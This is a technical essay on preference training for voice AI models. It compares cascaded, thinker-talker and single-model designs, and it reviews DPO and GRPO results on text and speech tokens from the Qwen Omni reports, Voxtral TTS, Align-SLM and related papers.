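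Woo and colleagues argue that the verbalizer adds no new safety risk because it only rephrases. But rephrasing lowered SciBench accuracy by about three points with Qwen2.5-7B and two with GPT-4o mini, so it sometimes loses the right answer. A safety filter should therefore check the verbalizer's output, which is what the user hears.

### Lost tone, unheard delivery and accumulated errors

Transcripts leave out tone of voice, which is a problem for cascades and much less of one for thinker-talker models. Even for cascades, the loss has so far mattered less than one might expect, because models that take audio as input make little use of tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with cascades built on the speech recognizer Whisper. When identifying emotion in lines from the sitcom *Friends*, a cascade with Qwen2.5-7B got 51.8% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash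 got 51.9%, and three open speech-input models got between 30% and 44%. Billa could still recover pitch and loudness from the last layers of Ultravox, one of the open models, but erasing that information lowered its emotion score by only 3.1 points.

This reply may not hold for newer models. Gemini already beat the same cascade on sarcasm by 68.1% to 60.0%, and all four models predate 2026. Billa himself blames the way developers train these models, which they can change, whereas a plain transcript will never carry a sarcastic tone of voice.

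A reward computed only from text also ignores how the answer sounds, so an answer that the voice garbles scores as well as one that it reads clearly. Judges can instead listen to the spoken answer, as SpeechPref's annotators did, while the loss still trains only the text module. Wording does seem to affect delivery. In *EVA-Bench*, two cascades that used the same text-to-speech model, Voxtral, scored 0.98 and 0.91 for speaking their text accurately. Developers can also steer the voice without training it. Qwen3-Omni's talker, for example, accepts its own system prompt. But if the talker misreads even plain words, the talker itself has to be trained.

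The last of these objections is that errors accumulate, because the language model in a cascade inherits the recognizer's mistakes. Laskar and colleagues tested this by giving the same models requests that require a tool call, either as the original text, as audio read by a synthetic voice, or as a transcript of that audio. Compared with the original text, scores out of 100 were 1.7 to 5.2 points lower with the transcript and 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with the audio. Using the audio directly therefore avoided very little of the loss, at least with clear speech.

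Results on difficult audio are more mixed. When background talkers were as loud as the speaker, Billa's main cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on text classification, and the speech-input models lost up to 12.7. Bogavelli and colleagues found the opposite with a French accent and coffee-shop noise combined: cascades' task completion fell by 19 percentage points on average, while the average for speech-to-speech systems stayed within 5 points of its level on clean audio. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a news story can still be classified as sports if the recognizer misses a word, but one wrong character in a confirmation code makes the call fail. Across the seven cascades in *EVA-Bench*, accuracy on names, dates and codes correlated with task completion at 0.93. That makes the recognizer the obvious part to improve, and a developer can replace it without retraining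 the language model.

The choice of parts can matter more than the choice of architecture. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, two cascades with the same main components completed 70% and 71% of calls. Gemini 2.5 Native Audio completed 64%, and a pipeline made entirely of Nvidia models completed 43%. Speech-to-speech agents also complete far fewer tasks than text agents. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the best voice agent completed 51% of tasks with clean audio and 38% in realistic conditions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

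Training only the text module does not fix problems with timing. About 57% of the preference pairs that Wu and colleagues built from problem replies in real conversations with Moshi concerned only timing, mostly cases where Moshi failed to answer soon enough. A text model in a cascade can't learn from such a pair, because the words may be fine and a separate component decides when to speak. Moshi's silences are partly specific to Moshi, so they don't show how often a cascade would mistime its replies. But in *EVA-Bench*, cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58 on turn-taking, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for speech-to-speech systems.

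## The case for training the text module and the speech decoder separately

If a talker reads "sixteen" as "sixty", training on text will not fix it. Developers can train the talker too and still use every method they have for aligning text. They then reward the thinker for the content of the reply and the talker for how reliably and naturally it speaks.

Training the text module and the speech decoder separately applies each judgement to the weights that can act on it. When one score covers a whole spoken reply, training can make correct words less likely because the delivery was flat, as can happen in WavAlign. If both recordings in a talker's preference pair contain the same words, they can differ only in delivery. The two parts can also learn from very different data. Qwen3.5-Omni's talker trained on more than 20 million hours of speech, and whether the speakers gave good answers doesn't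 matter for this training.

### The thinker's three stages

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a full recipe of this kind. For the thinker, the Qwen Team first trains several specialist models from the same Qwen3.5 base model, using SFT and reinforcement learning. Some specialize in text tasks such as coding and reasoning, others in vision or audio. The specialists then generate training data in their own areas, and the team trains the thinker on all of it. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

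After this stage, the thinker still answered spoken questions worse than typed ones. To close the gap, the Qwen Team took questions that existed in both forms, had the model answer the typed version, and used that answer as the training target for the spoken version. If the model answers the typed question about ounces clearly and correctly, it learns to give the same answer to the spoken one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations. It is meant to keep the model from switching languages for no reason, drifting out of a persona, or forgetting earlier instructions in long conversations. The Qwen Team describes the rewards only in general terms.

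Adding audio and vision only slightly reduced the model's ability with text. The larger version, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and its text-only counterpart both score 89.7 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores slightly higher on the harder IFBench (52.6 to 51.1) and up to three points lower on tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use. The biggest drop is five points, on a test with long documents. The Qwen Team credits the last two stages for the instruction-following scores, but a comparison of finished models can't show which stage helped.

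My reservation about the second stage is that its target answers are replies to typed questions, so any habits that suit readers, such as long lists, carry over to speech. Cho and colleagues found that listeners dislike this, and the third stage doesn't target it.

### The talker's four stages

The talker first learns to turn text and its context into speech from the 20 million hours of recordings, which include examples of following instructions about how to speak. Recordings on this scale contain errors, which the talker also learns. In the second stage, the Qwen Team therefore sorts the data by quality and continues training on the better part, which reduces hallucinations (skipped, repeated or invented words). This stage also extends the talker's context to 64,000 tokens.

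The third stage is preference training. The talker first learns through DPO from preference pairs in several languages, built from human annotations, and then through GSPO from rule-based rewards. GSPO is the variant of GRPO that verl-omni's recipe uses on a thinker. Finally, light fine-tuning teaches the talker particular voices.

The two earlier models show how the recipe grew:

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
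|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker's training after pretraining | Instruction fine-tuning | SFT, distillation, GSPO | Specialist distillation, typed answers as targets for spoken questions, reinforcement learning on conversations |
| Talker's preference pairs | Two spoken versions of the same text | Multilingual speech samples | Multilingual speech samples |
| Who or what ranked them | Word errors and pause errors | Not stated | Human annotators |
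| Further talker rewards | None | None | Rule-based, with GSPO |
| What the talker receives | Text and the thinker's hidden states | Text, with audio and visual features | Text, with audio and visual features |

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* reports preference training only for the talker. This training lowered the talker's error rate from 7.97% to 6.54% on the hard part of Seed-TTS-Eval, a standard test in which a model reads a text aloud and a speech recognizer checks the words.

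The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* adds reinforcement learning for the thinker, with two kinds of reward. Fixed rules score answers to tasks where they can be checked, such as math and code. For open-ended tasks, a language model judges the answer, comparing it with a reference answer where one exists. Both kinds of reward score the thinker's text.

By the time of Qwen3.5-Omni, human annotators were ranking the talker's speech. Their rankings should help with naturalness, since a word error count doesn't measure whether a reading sounds bored or lively, but the Qwen Team doesn't say what the annotators listened for.

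### DPO when both responses say the same thing

DPO for a talker uses the same formula as before, except that the prompt $x$ now includes the words to speak and context such as a voice sample. $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the speech tokens of the better and worse recordings.

Suppose the thinker has written "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" and the talker generates several recordings of it. A recording that says "sixty" instead of "sixteen" becomes $y^-$, and a clean one becomes $y^+$. The loss makes the clean recording more likely relative to the faulty one. It doesn't depend on whether sixteen is the right answer, because the text to read is the same for both recordings.

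The formula needs a probability for each recording, and some speech decoders don't supply one for every part of the sound. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in a text-to-speech model from Mistral. The model produces 12.5 frames a second, each with 37 tokens. One is a semantic token, trained to match the internal states of a speech recognizer, so it mostly carries what the voice is saying. The other 36 are acoustic tokens, which carry the details of how the voice sounds. A 2.5-second reply has about 31 semantic tokens and 1,100 acoustic ones.

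A language model built on Ministral 3B generates the semantic tokens one by one, each with a probability, so the standard DPO loss works for them. A smaller network generates the acoustic tokens by flow matching. For each frame, it starts with random noise and moves that noise in eight steps toward a set of acoustic values, which the system then rounds to the nearest tokens. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction and distance to move. It trains on real acoustic values mixed with noise and learns to predict the velocity from the noise to the real values.

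This network doesn't directly give a probability for the finished sound, but it does give an error. If its predicted velocities fit a recording well, that recording is close to what it would generate. Liu and colleagues therefore use the error in place of the log-probability. Write $E_\theta(a)$ for the squared velocity error of the model in training, summed over the frames of a recording with acoustic values $a$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for the same error under the reference model:

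$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{acoustic}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\Big[\big(E_\theta(a^+) - E_\theta(a^-)\big) - \big(E_{\text{ref}}(a^+) - E_{\text{ref}}(a^-)\big)\Big]\right)\right]$$

Suppose the reference model has an error of 10 on both recordings. Training starts from that model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the trained model's error falls to 9 on the better recording and rises to 11 on the worse one, the bracket becomes −2 and, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss drops to 0.31. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can also fall while the model gets worse at both recordings.

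The errors depend on the noise drawn at random during training, so Liu and colleagues gave both models the same noise for each recording. Otherwise, one model could look better by chance. They also tried dividing the errors by the length of the preferred recording, but this made training unstable.

They add the two losses with equal weight but set $\beta$ to 0.1 for semantic tokens and 0.5 for acoustic ones, because training was sensitive to the acoustic loss. The two values aren't on a common scale, since one multiplies log-probabilities and the other multiplies squared errors, so a $\beta$ five times as high doesn't necessarily keep the acoustic side five times as close to the reference model.

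The other training settings are just as conservative. The learning rate is only $8 \times 10^{-8}$, and training keeps the original pretraining loss on high-quality speech alongside the DPO loss. Training stops after one pass through the data, because longer training on synthetic data made the speech more robotic.

To make the pairs, a language model writes varied lines that continue or answer what the speaker in a voice sample said. The speech model then reads each line several times in that voice. The winning and losing readings are chosen using automatic measures, including word error rate, similarity to the original voice, steadiness of volume, and the score from UTMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate a recording.

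| Test | Word error rate before DPO | After DPO | Change in UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | +0.07 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | +0.07 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | +0.05 |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | +0.13 |
| Seed-TTS-Eval | 1.58% | 1.23% | +0.04 |

The word error rate fell in eight of nine languages. The model skipped fewer words, and its volume faded less often toward the end of a recording. The error rate did not fall in Hindi, which had the largest gain in predicted quality (UTMOS). A developer who checked only UTMOS would therefore have ranked Hindi as the most improved language.

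### Word accuracy

Preference training can substantially improve a weaker speech model. In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) trained a 530-million-parameter model on 980 hours of speech. It got 14.2% of words wrong on 706 English sentences from Seed-TTS-Eval, and DPO cut this to 7.0%.

The pipeline built its preference pairs without human annotators. The model generated 20 to 30 recordings of each text, and a speech recognizer sorted them into those with the right words and those with errors. From each group, the pipeline chose one recording by word accuracy, voice similarity and how steadily the speech moved through the text. It kept the pair only if a second recognizer gave the same result and the preferred recording was closer to the target voice. This produced 156,000 pairs.

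They then added a second term to the loss, which rewards a few attention heads for moving through the text from left to right, but only on preferred recordings. In a model that reads text aloud, these heads track the current place in the text, and hallucinations are more common when this tracking fails. The added term lowered the word error rate further, to 5.2%, and cut the share of sentences with at least four wrong content words from 1.4% to 0.6%.

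More of this pressure isn't always better. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same kind of term at full strength during supervised training, the heads became very focused, but the model still hallucinated in 28.6% of sentences, almost as often as the original model's 29.8%.

The gain in accuracy didn't make the speech less natural. Fifteen listeners compared recordings with no word errors, and they preferred the model with the extra term to the one with plain DPO by 46% to 34%, with the rest undecided. Voice assistants often have to read out postcodes and phone numbers, but on a harder set of these and tongue twisters, even the best model had a word error rate of 27%.

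*JoyVoice* (JD's SpeechTeam, 2025) applied DPO to a model with much less room to improve than one with a 14% error rate. The training pairs matched recordings that had no character errors with recordings that had at least one. DPO lowered the error rate from 1.13% to 0.73% in Chinese, roughly a third fewer errors, and from 1.75% to 1.45% in English, roughly a sixth fewer.

### What the ranking leaves out

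All of these word-accuracy gains depend on a ranking that mostly measures word accuracy. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) describes a direct test of how much the ranking matters in the related task of isolating one person's voice from a mixture. The model generated 16 candidate outputs for each mixture, and ranking these candidates by three measures produced three sets of preference pairs. The choice of measure determined whether DPO improved the speech overall or only taught the model to exploit the measure.

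Voxtral's developers ran into a similar problem outside preference training. When they turned up a setting that makes the voice follow its prompt more closely, nearly every automatic score improved, but human evaluators found that the model stuck too closely to the voice sample and missed emotions implied by the text. In the same team's tests of two commercial systems, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 did better on most automatic measures, but people preferred ElevenLabs v3.

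This favors Qwen3.5-Omni's use of human annotators, at least for naturalness. Automatic ranking is still useful for checking words, because a speech recognizer can catch "sixty" spoken instead of "sixteen" across 156,000 pairs, while human listeners would be slow and expensive. A sensible approach would use the recognizer to check the words and people to judge the delivery.

### Neither stage rewards the whole reply

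Suppose the thinker answers "1 lb = 16 oz" and a judge that scores the text gives it full marks. The talker then produces several recordings of that answer, and training rewards the best one even if all of them are awkward to listen to. The talker may learn to read the abbreviations properly, but the thinker never learns to write "There are sixteen ounces in a pound." Separate training also allows a cheerful voice to deliver sad news, since one judge scores only the words and the other may score only whether the voice read them well.

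Qwen3.5-Omni's tests have the same split. The Qwen Team counts its spoken-dialogue benchmarks, including VoiceBench, as tests of text output and evaluates speech generation separately. The model's score of 93.1 on VoiceBench therefore shows that it answers spoken questions well in text.

Rewarding the thinker for speech-friendly text during training, as Thonet and colleagues did with FaST, would fix the abbreviations without training the two stages together. Tone is harder to fix because it depends on the words and the voice together. A talker can infer some of it from the text, and listeners preferred Voxtral to both ElevenLabs models when only the words implied the emotion. But they preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS to Voxtral, so Voxtral could still infer much more from the text.

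*JoyVoice*, a paper from JD, offers some evidence on the drawbacks of separate training, although it concerns two stages within speech synthesis rather than a thinker and a talker. Many speech models generate speech tokens with one network and turn them into detailed sound with another. When only discrete tokens pass between the two, gradients cannot flow back, so the first network never learns which tokens lead to good sound. *JoyVoice* compares this arrangement with a joint model, in which the second network receives the first one's hidden states and both train together.

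At 25 speech tokens a second, joint training lowered the Chinese error rate from 1.16% to 0.97% and barely changed the English one. At 12.5 tokens a second, where each token has to carry more information, it lowered the error rate further, from 1.57% to 1.01% in Chinese and from 2.19% to 1.63% in English. Some of this improvement may come from the training data, because the separately trained version learned only from recordings of single speakers.

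Preference training made up for the difference at the higher rate. The separate version with DPO reached 0.73% in Chinese and 1.45% in English, compared with 0.97% and 1.69% for the joint version without DPO. The JD team doesn't report a joint version with DPO, which might be better still. For now, a developer with separate stages and good preference pairs loses little word accuracy, unless the speech tokens are heavily compressed.

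### Retraining the thinker changes what the talker receives

Separate training also assumes that one part stays compatible when the other changes. Developers usually update a thinker more often than a talker, because they keep adding skills and fixing answers. If the talker takes the thinker's hidden states as input, every update to the thinker changes that input, even for sentences whose words stay the same. *SHANKS*, for example, fine-tuned the thinker of Qwen2.5-Omni to reason silently and then passed its new hidden states to the talker.

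Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duopra*, measured the effect. They started from Realtime-Venus-Audio, a 9-billion-parameter thinker-talker model that can listen while it speaks, and trained its thinker to call software tools during a conversation. They used SFT on 12,800 sessions, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, and kept the talker's weights fixed throughout.

The training improved tool use, raising the share of spoken requests that the model completed correctly from 26.0% after SFT to 47.7% in the final version. But the speech became harder to understand. The rewards came from logs of the tool calls and from a language model that read the text of the replies, so the audio could get worse without lowering the reward.

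In this model, a small network called a projector connects the thinker to the talker. It converts each of the thinker's hidden states from a list of 4,096 numbers into the 768 that the talker takes in. The talker adds the result to its own representation of the current word. After the thinker changed, the projector still converted its hidden states the same way as before.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues repaired this by retraining only the projector. They ran the original thinker and the new one on the same conversations and saved both sets of hidden states. They then trained the projector to turn each new state into what the old projector would have produced from the old state. Write $u_j^0$ for the old output at spoken token $j$ and $u_j^{\phi}$ for the new one, with $\phi$ for the projector's weights and $\phi_0$ for their original values:

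$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[1 - \cos\!\left(u_j^{\phi}, u_j^0\right)\right] + \lambda \lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert_2^2$$

The cosine measures whether the two outputs point in the same direction, and the second term keeps the weights near their original values. The repair uses no preference pairs or ranked recordings. The projector has 3.7 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model, and the repair took 450 training steps on 931 sessions.

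Retraining the projector while keeping the new thinker unchanged cut the character error rate in Chinese by more than half and also lowered the word error rate in English. The thinker and talker were identical in both conditions, so the errors that disappeared came from the connection between them. The result comes from a single base model, and the projector was selected on the same test set, so the gain on fresh data may be smaller.

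The repair can't restore behavior that the thinker itself has lost. After training, the model stopped producing backchannels, the short "mm-hm" sounds people make while listening. A better projector doesn't bring them back, because the thinker controls when the model speaks. The repair could also remove useful changes, because it aims to match the old thinker's signal. If new training had taught the thinker to convey a gentler tone through its hidden states, the repair would tend to erase that tone.

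Qwen3-Omni's design avoids much of this problem because its talker doesn't receive the thinker's hidden states for the words. The Qwen Team argues that this loses almost nothing, since the words hold effectively the same information as those states. Updating the thinker could still change the audio and visual features it passes to the talker, but for Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni this risk is inferred from the architecture.

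## The case for training one model on text and speech together

A single model has no separate talker that can become mismatched when training changes the words. It can also learn which words and delivery work together. Suppose a user has just failed a driving test, and the assistant's voice conveys sympathy well but makes jokes sound flat. A judge who reads the text gives a gentle joke 5 out of 5 and plain sympathy 4, so text training favors the joke. Training the talker separately then rewards the best of several flat readings. A judge who hears the complete replies might give the joke 2 and the sympathy 4, and training on those scores would favor sympathy.

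Separate training first optimizes the words $y^T$ for a text reward, $R_T(y^T)$, then optimizes the speech $y^S$ for a reward given those words, $R_S(y^S \mid y^T)$. Joint training optimizes words and speech together for a single reward, $R(y^T, y^S)$. The results differ whenever the words that score best as text are not the best words for that voice.

A text module could also learn to drop the joke if its judge scored the spoken audio, but the training could change only the words. In a single model, the same score can push the speech tokens toward a livelier delivery. It can also shape timing. A short silence before "I'm sorry" can sound thoughtful, while the same silence before the price of a coffee sounds like a dropped connection. A cascade leaves that silence to a separate component, whereas a model like Moshi chooses it along with the words and the sound. As in WavAlign, though, a single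 score can't separate the effects of words, sound and timing.

### Preference training on speech tokens alone

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the first preference training for a textless model, which has only speech tokens to train. Textless models of that time often repeated phrases, made grammatical mistakes or became incoherent. The team started from TWIST, a model that continues a spoken passage and has versions with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. TWIST's developers initialized it from a text language model and then trained it to predict speech tokens.

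To build preference pairs, Lin and colleagues gave the model about three seconds of an audiobook and sampled several continuations. A vocoder turned each one into sound, the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed it, and Mistral 7B, a text language model, rated the transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was. Auto-BLEU measured how often pairs of words recurred within the transcript. A continuation qualified as preferred if it scored at least 3 and repeated little, and as rejected if it scored 1 or repeated too much. In a second round, they sampled from the improved model and raised the score thresholds to 4 for preferred continuations and 2 for rejected ones.

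DPO then compared the speech tokens of the two continuations. Text determined the ranking but never entered the loss.

The table shows results for the larger model. In the two StoryCloze tests, the model must pick the more plausible of two endings to a spoken story, so guessing scores 50%. The wrong ending is random in the easier test and written to be tempting in the harder one. GPT-4o rated transcripts of the model's own continuations on a scale of 1 to 5.

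| | Easier StoryCloze | Harder StoryCloze | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST before DPO | 75.4% | 55.1% | 2.70 |
| After one round | 83.8% | 59.1% | 3.50 |
| After two rounds with more data | 86.8% | 61.1% | 3.50 |
| Speech recognizer and text model | 94.8% | 75.7% | not reported |
| Humans | 90.2% | 79.2% | 4.25 |

Ten listeners rated continuations of each of 100 prompts, and the average score for meaningfulness also rose, from 3.48 to 3.73. The audiobooks' real continuations scored only 3.50, probably because they relied on parts of the story that the listeners hadn't heard.

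The contrast between good and bad continuations mattered. With the smaller model, DPO raised the easier StoryCloze score from 69.7% to 74.2%, while ordinary next-token training on the same data raised it only to 70.7%. The choice of judge also mattered. When Lin and colleagues ranked continuations by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, perplexity fell by more than half but the StoryCloze score dropped to 67.7%.

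Predicted audio quality rose slightly in the larger model and barely changed in the smaller one, even though the judge never received the audio. Lin and colleagues point out that unclear speech leads to transcription errors, so the recognizer acts as an indirect check on clarity.

These results show that training on speech tokens can improve a model's words, but they don't test whether it improves words and tone together. TWIST's tokens also make the task easier than it would be for most voice models. They come from a set of only 500 codes, run at no more than 25 a second, and mostly capture what a speaker says rather than how. A loss on them is therefore closer to a loss on words than a loss on Moshi's 100 codes a second would be. Even so, TWIST's score on the harder StoryCloze test stayed almost 15 points below that of a speech recognizer paired with a text model.

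Textless training could work for languages that people speak but don't write, an advantage that a better text model can't remove. For these languages, Lin and colleagues suggest translating the speech into a widely written language before the judge scores it.

### Several rewards in one model

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full argument for joint training because it also rewards the sound. Its main model uses a single network built from a 1.7-billion-parameter text model. At each turn, the model transcribes the user's speech, writes a text plan and then generates speech tokens for that plan.

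They sampled replies to turns in Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of recorded telephone conversations, and built a separate set of preference pairs for each quality they wanted to improve:

| Reward | What the pair compares | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Two text plans | Scores above 6 out of 10 with a language model, with little repetition | Scores below 5 or repeats too much | 51,100 |
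| Audio quality | Two recordings of the same text | Highest UTMOS score | Lowest UTMOS score | 32,000 |
| Intelligibility | Two recordings of the same text | Lowest word error rate | Word error rate at least 5 points higher | 61,000 |
| Emotion | Two recordings of the same text | Closest in emotion to the human's real reply | Furthest from it | 21,600 |

Pairs about meaning use only the text terms in the loss, and the other three kinds use only the speech terms. Adding the speech terms for the meaning pairs brought no further gain. One network trains on a mix of all the sets, but no single pair compares one combination of words and tone with another.

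Each figure in the table's "one reward" row comes from a model trained only on that column's reward. The emotion rank is a system's average place when replies are ranked by emotional similarity to the human replies, so lower is better.

| Training | Meaning (0 to 10) | Replies scoring below 5 | UTMOS | Word error rate | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.18 | 10.2% | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
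| One reward | 6.33 | 7.1% | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 8.5% | 2.85 | 1.0% | not reported |
| All four rewards | 6.33 | 7.5% | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

The word error rate is the strongest evidence for combining rewards. Training for intelligibility alone lowered it to 3.3%, and adding the rewards for meaning and audio quality lowered it to 1.0%. The combined models kept most of the gain in audio quality and nearly all of the gain in meaning. The gain in meaning came mainly from fewer bad replies.

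All of these scores are automatic, and each comes from a single training run. UTMOS was both the training target and the test, so some of its rise may not be audible. The error rates also come from a favorable setup, because the system generated ten recordings of every reply and kept the one that best matched its text, which a live assistant would have little time to do.

Training with the emotion reward alone improved the model's emotion rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but training with all four rewards worsened it to 3.00. Arora, Tian and colleagues suspect that the reward for meaning encourages safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. When a user began a story with "The problem I had when I went into teaching", the trained model answered, "Yeah, I think that's true." The emotion pairs were also the smallest set, at 13% of the total, so the other rewards may have outweighed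 them.

If the first explanation is right, part of the problem is that both recordings in an emotion pair contain the same words. The model can learn the best way to say a bland sentence, but not that a different sentence would have sounded warmer. A reward on the whole reply could teach it to choose the warmer sentence, but the experiment didn't include one.

The same method can train a duplex model, which listens while it speaks. The duplex model in this study works in blocks of two seconds. For each block, it writes the next few words and voices them, without knowing what the user is about to say. A judge can rate a finished reply much more easily than a two-second fragment, so the preference applies to the whole reply and the loss adds up its blocks:

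$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid h_b)$$

Here $y_b$ is block $b$ of the reply, and $h_b$ is everything the user and the model have said before it. If listeners would prefer one six-second reply to another, training raises the probability of each of the preferred reply's three blocks, given the context in which the model generated it. Training reinforces a weak block in a good reply as much as the strong ones.

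The duplex model's ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording with the human replies, rose from 19.8 to 23.1, but the judge's score for meaning rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. Arora, Tian and colleagues report no results for this model's tone or timing, although a duplex model has the most to gain in those areas.

### Why the text has to run ahead of the speech

StepFun's Step-Audio Team (2025), in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, tested how much text helps a model that also generates speech tokens. They trained a backbone with 130 billion parameters to answer spoken questions in five output formats, and GPT-4o scored the answers:

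| Output format | Chat | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tokens only | 1.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 text tokens, then 50 speech tokens, repeated | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 text tokens, then 5 speech tokens, repeated | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All text first, then all speech | 4.01 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10 text tokens, then 15 speech tokens, repeated | 4.03 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Without text, the model got almost nothing right, despite its size and its pretraining on 800 billion tokens of text. The two formats at the bottom of the table are hard to rank. Every relevance and factuality score is a multiple of 1/95, which suggests that GPT-4o marked 95 answers as right or wrong. If so, the 10:15 format got 64 answers factually right and the text-first format got 55, a gap that could easily be chance.

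Generating text before speech helps because each token can depend only on earlier ones. When a model is asked how many ounces are in a pound and generates the text token for "sixteen" first, the speech tokens only have to pronounce it. Without that text, the model has to find the answer while generating speech, even though it learned most of what it can say about ounces from text. Having the text first also helps with intonation, which depends on the words still to come. A speaker's pitch moves differently at the start of a list than at the end of a statement.

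In the 10:15 format, the text runs far ahead of the speech. Ten text tokens cover roughly three seconds of English, while the 15 speech tokens after them last only 0.36 seconds, because this model uses about 42 speech tokens a second. The whole text of "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" would come before the first sound. In the 6:50 format, the text stays only just ahead, because six text tokens cover 1.5 to 2 seconds and the 50 speech tokens after them last 1.2 seconds. The Step-Audio Team says quality improves when the text already covers the speech that follows it.

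That explanation doesn't account for the 3:5 format. After three rounds, a model using it has produced nine text tokens and 15 speech tokens, almost the same as the 10:15 format after one round. Its text is well ahead of its speech, yet it scored zero. So keeping text ahead of speech seems necessary for good answers but not sufficient.

A relevance score of zero also suggests that the output broke down altogether, not that the model knew less. Switching between text and speech every few tokens may have been too hard to learn. Another of the team's experiments shows how sensitive the model was to format. To get replies that change emotion or speed partway through, the team joined recordings in different styles. The model learned to make these changes when the team kept markers around each recording, but it hardly ever changed style with two other ways of joining them.

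The finished model, whose preference training masks speech tokens, provides some evidence for the joint approach. Human raters scored it above Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni in seven of nine categories, including control of emotion. According to *Step-Audio-AQAA*, the team's earlier combination of a text-writing model and text-to-speech could not change emotion or speed from sentence to sentence. But because the weights are shared, the new model's other abilities were seriously damaged when enough songs were added to teach it to sing.

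### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI's voice products have moved toward using a single model. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a cascade that lost information between its parts and responded slowly. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, processed and generated audio in one model but still waited for the user to stop talking. GPT-Live-1, launched in July 2026, is a duplex model that decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) says that training a model to understand and generate speech directly preserves details that transcription loses.

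But GPT-Live-1 passes questions that need search or longer reasoning to a separate model, at launch GPT-5.5, and works the result into the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. The voice model therefore needs its own alignment training for everything it says directly, while the substance of delegated answers depends on a model that OpenAI can align separately.

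OpenAI is less specific about how it trained the voice model. According to the system card, OpenAI used the same infrastructure to train it to respond safely as it uses for its flagship models. Testers first tried a version with no safety training, and OpenAI used their early findings to focus the work on areas such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. OpenAI also trained age-appropriate behavior into the model instead of relying only on outside filters. None of these three documents explains whether the model writes text as it speaks, which tokens the preference loss scores, or whether the judge hears audio or reads a transcript. OpenAI opened the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on November 19, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

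Even less information is available about GPT-Realtime-2, the voice model OpenAI released to developers in May 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article on the release, lists the model's architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Google DeepMind's model card for its live voice model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and produces both audio and text. For the architecture and training data, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The Flash Live card mentions automated and human safety evaluations during and after training, but it describes no preference training for speech and doesn't explain how the audio and text outputs depend on each other.

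## Whether preference training should score speech tokens

The evidence comes from open models and favors not scoring speech tokens. It is strong for DPO, where scoring them has badly damaged both the answers and the voice, and weaker for GRPO, where the difference can be as small as a point.

### One score for a thousand speech tokens

A ten-second reply from Moshi takes 125 frames of eight codes each, or 1,000 speech tokens. The text stream adds 125 tokens, of which about 40 are words or parts of words and the rest are padding. Speech therefore makes up 89% of the reply's tokens.

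Suppose GRPO samples four ten-second replies to the question about ounces, and a judge scores them 4, 3, 3 and 2 out of 5. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the scores into 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The last reply scored low because it gives the answer as seventeen. Training applies the same −1.41 to all 1,125 of its tokens to make them less likely. But the mistake is in only one or two text tokens, and arguably in none of the speech tokens, because the voice read "seventeen" correctly.

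Over many replies, the undeserved pushes partly cancel out, because the same pronunciation of "ounces" appears in good answers as well as bad ones. If each token added an independent random push of the same size, the noise left over would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. Scoring all 1,125 tokens would then produce three times as much noise as scoring only the 125 text positions, with no more information about the mistake.

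DPO also gives every token the same weight. Write $m$ for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

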